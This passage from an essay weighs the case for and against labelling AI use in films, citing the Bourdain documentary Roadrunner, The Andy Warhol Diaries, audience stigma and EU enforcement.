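The simplest reason for studios to disclose their use of AI is that people who object to it can't act on their objection without knowing which films use it. Abel and Johnson's experiment with the unfinished story suggests that most of them wouldn't act on it anyway. If so, labels should do studios little damage, which makes the finding a weak argument for withholding them.

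Disclosure could also protect artists' reputations. According to Jon Erwin, some critics of *Young Washington* blamed AI for effects made by conventional methods. When viewers don't know what the software did, they may credit or blame it for everything. A label specifying what AI did would let them assume that people did the rest. It would not help the artists whose pictures trained the model, because it would not name them.

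The case for disclosure is stronger for documentaries, because viewers treat them as evidence. In *Roadrunner* (2021), a film about the chef Anthony Bourdain, the director Morgan Neville used software to voice a few lines that Bourdain had written but never recorded. The public learned of this from an interview after the film came out. Viewers knew Bourdain was dead, but they could not tell the generated lines from the many real recordings in the film. *The Andy Warhol Diaries* (2022) used an AI copy of Warhol's voice far more but disclosed it on screen, and it caused much less controversy.

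Audiences usually recognise a re-enactment, and an actor reading a dead man's letters does not pass for him. This weakens documentary-makers' argument that they have always used both techniques. Their stronger argument is that a label on every altered frame would distract from the film, but a distinctive border or a short note at the start avoids most of the distraction.

### Why not?

Wiggin, a media law firm, argues that labelling fiction is "like fitting a square peg in a round hole", because cinema-goers already know that the story is invented and it is unclear whom the label protects. This is persuasive when AI is used for a ruined city, but less so when it is used for acting. People who know that a character is fictional still believe that they are watching someone perform, and they may admire the actor or vote for an award on that basis. The Commission makes roughly the same distinction.

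Studios could also fairly complain that the stigma is out of proportion to how much AI they use. In the experiments on writing, people rated the same work lower when they thought AI had helped. A film-maker who admits to 30 seconds of animated photographs may get the same headlines as one who generated an hour. A label that states the amount should reduce this problem, though many people will notice only the word "AI". The stigma might also fade as labels become common, as it largely has for computer graphics, but this is a guess and would not help the first film-makers to disclose.

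Unclear thresholds make disclosure rules difficult but not unworkable. Film ratings have lasted for decades even though nobody can say exactly how much violence makes a film unsuitable for a 12-year-old. The Commission has shown that a regulator can partly clarify a threshold by listing examples. In the hardest cases, such as Fincher's lips, a studio could avoid the argument by adding a short note.

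The most serious objection is that labelling puts honest studios at a disadvantage. A studio that questions its vendors and reports the answers will have more labelled films than one that doesn't ask, and viewers may assume the second studio's films are free of AI. Only a compulsory scheme can solve this, and only if cheats have a reasonable chance of being caught. In the EU anyone may complain to the authorities, who can impose fines large enough to matter even to a large studio. But someone first has to suspect that a performance is partly artificial, and audiences won't if the vendor has done its job well.
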